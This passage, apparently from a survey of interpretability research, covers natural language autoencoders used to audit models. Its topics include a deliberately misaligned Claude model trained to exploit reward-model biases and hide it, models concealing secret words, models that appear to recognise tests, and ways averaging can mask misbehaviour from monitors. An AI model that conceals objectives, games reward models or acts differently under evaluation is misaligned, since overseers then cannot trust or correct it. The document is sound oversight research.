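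Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B answered some questions more accurately from the NLA passages than from the original text. The questions asked for the author's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author, and the result held under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. By the data processing inequality, the passages cannot contain more information about the author than the text does. But they contain more *usable* information, because the verbaliser had put into words what the model could not otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did.

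### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included one towards recipes with chocolate and one against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

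An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. In earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues, such agents succeeded when the SAE's training data included the fictional documents, but failed when it didn't. A concept that is rare in an SAE's training data is unlikely to get its own latent, as described in the section on Claude 3 Sonnet.

This time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and an NLA only on general text. They report that the NLA's passages sometimes named the Oxford study, even on generic prompts, while the SAE had latents for individual biases but none for reward-model bias. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the cause in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability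 tools.

The NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agents found. When the agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the fictional documents, they often found these documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help further.

### Knowledge that the decoder already has

The NLA's training text did not include the documents, but its verbaliser and reconstructor began as copies of the audited model, which had learned from them. A code does not have to transmit what its decoder already has. If K is knowledge that the encoder and decoder share, the information still needed to specify a message X is

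H(X|K) = H(X) − I(X;K)

For example, describing 47 of the biases to a stranger would take several paragraphs. Someone who already has the list of 52 only needs to know which five to leave out. There are about 2.6 million ways to choose five from 52, so specifying the five takes about 21 bits.

An NLA stores the shared knowledge in its weights. A phrase such as "known reward-model biases" can stand for whatever the audited model learned from the fictional documents, because the reconstructor started with the same associations. Those weights don't count towards the rate, just as a codebook doesn't count towards the length of each message. An SAE has to learn a direction for the concept from the activations it is trained on, and general text gave it little chance to do so.

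The comparison therefore changed two things at once. The NLA used English instead of latents, and it started with knowledge from the audited model. Training another NLA from the original Haiku 3.5 would help separate these effects.

Shared knowledge can also produce false evidence. The verbaliser might mention the Oxford study because its own weights contain the association, regardless of what the activation represents. A phrase that appeared equally often for every activation would carry no information about any of them. Such a phrase would still help an auditor looking for what the model has learned, but it would not show that the model was using the knowledge at that moment.

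The difference between layers suggests that the activation does matter. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the references to reward models came from the weights alone, we would expect them at both layers.

Torrielli and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They took published verbalisers for four ordinary models and applied them without retraining to copies of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalisers' passages named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. Different copies concealed different words (moon, ship or snow). At positions where the input text was identical, the passages named the word concealed by the copy being described 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's weights can explain that difference, so the information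 must have come from the activations.

A verbaliser therefore does not need to share everything the audited model has learned. But these verbalisers already had the concepts of a moon, a ship and snow, and lacked only the fact that a particular copy was concealing one of them. A fictional study that a verbaliser has never encountered would be a harder test.

### Whether a good reconstruction is a good explanation

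*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a passage identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, "the woman with the red umbrella" can identify someone in a crowd even if the umbrella belongs to a friend.

Experiments that change the model's behaviour provide a more independent test. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, an NLA passage described a plan to end it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the passage to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection, but the added vector carries the content of the edit, so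 the model may be responding to that content as it would to a prompt. The results therefore don't establish that the original passage correctly described a plan or a belief.

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to using NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs generally became less common when they made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that the signs would change in the same way if the activations recorded only that a prompt looks artificial. The results are good evidence that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the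 model believes it is being tested.

### How far auditors can rely on the passages

The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple program to choose which positions to read based on their place in the conversation, such as the markers just before a reply. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of the positions achieved about 96% of the success rate of reading them all.

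Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over several tokens and describing the average. A concept present at only one of 16 tokens then has a sixteenth of its strength, while one present at all 16 keeps its full strength. The descriptions revealed secret words less often as the window grew, because references to those words were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. Signs that the model knew it was fabricating information became easier to find as the window grew, until it was longer than the fabricated text. Averaging can therefore hide a brief sign of misbehaviour even if the NLA would describe it well at the right token.

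Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers read the passages mainly for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA passages referred to Russian long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

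Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May 2026, however, Anthropic considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.
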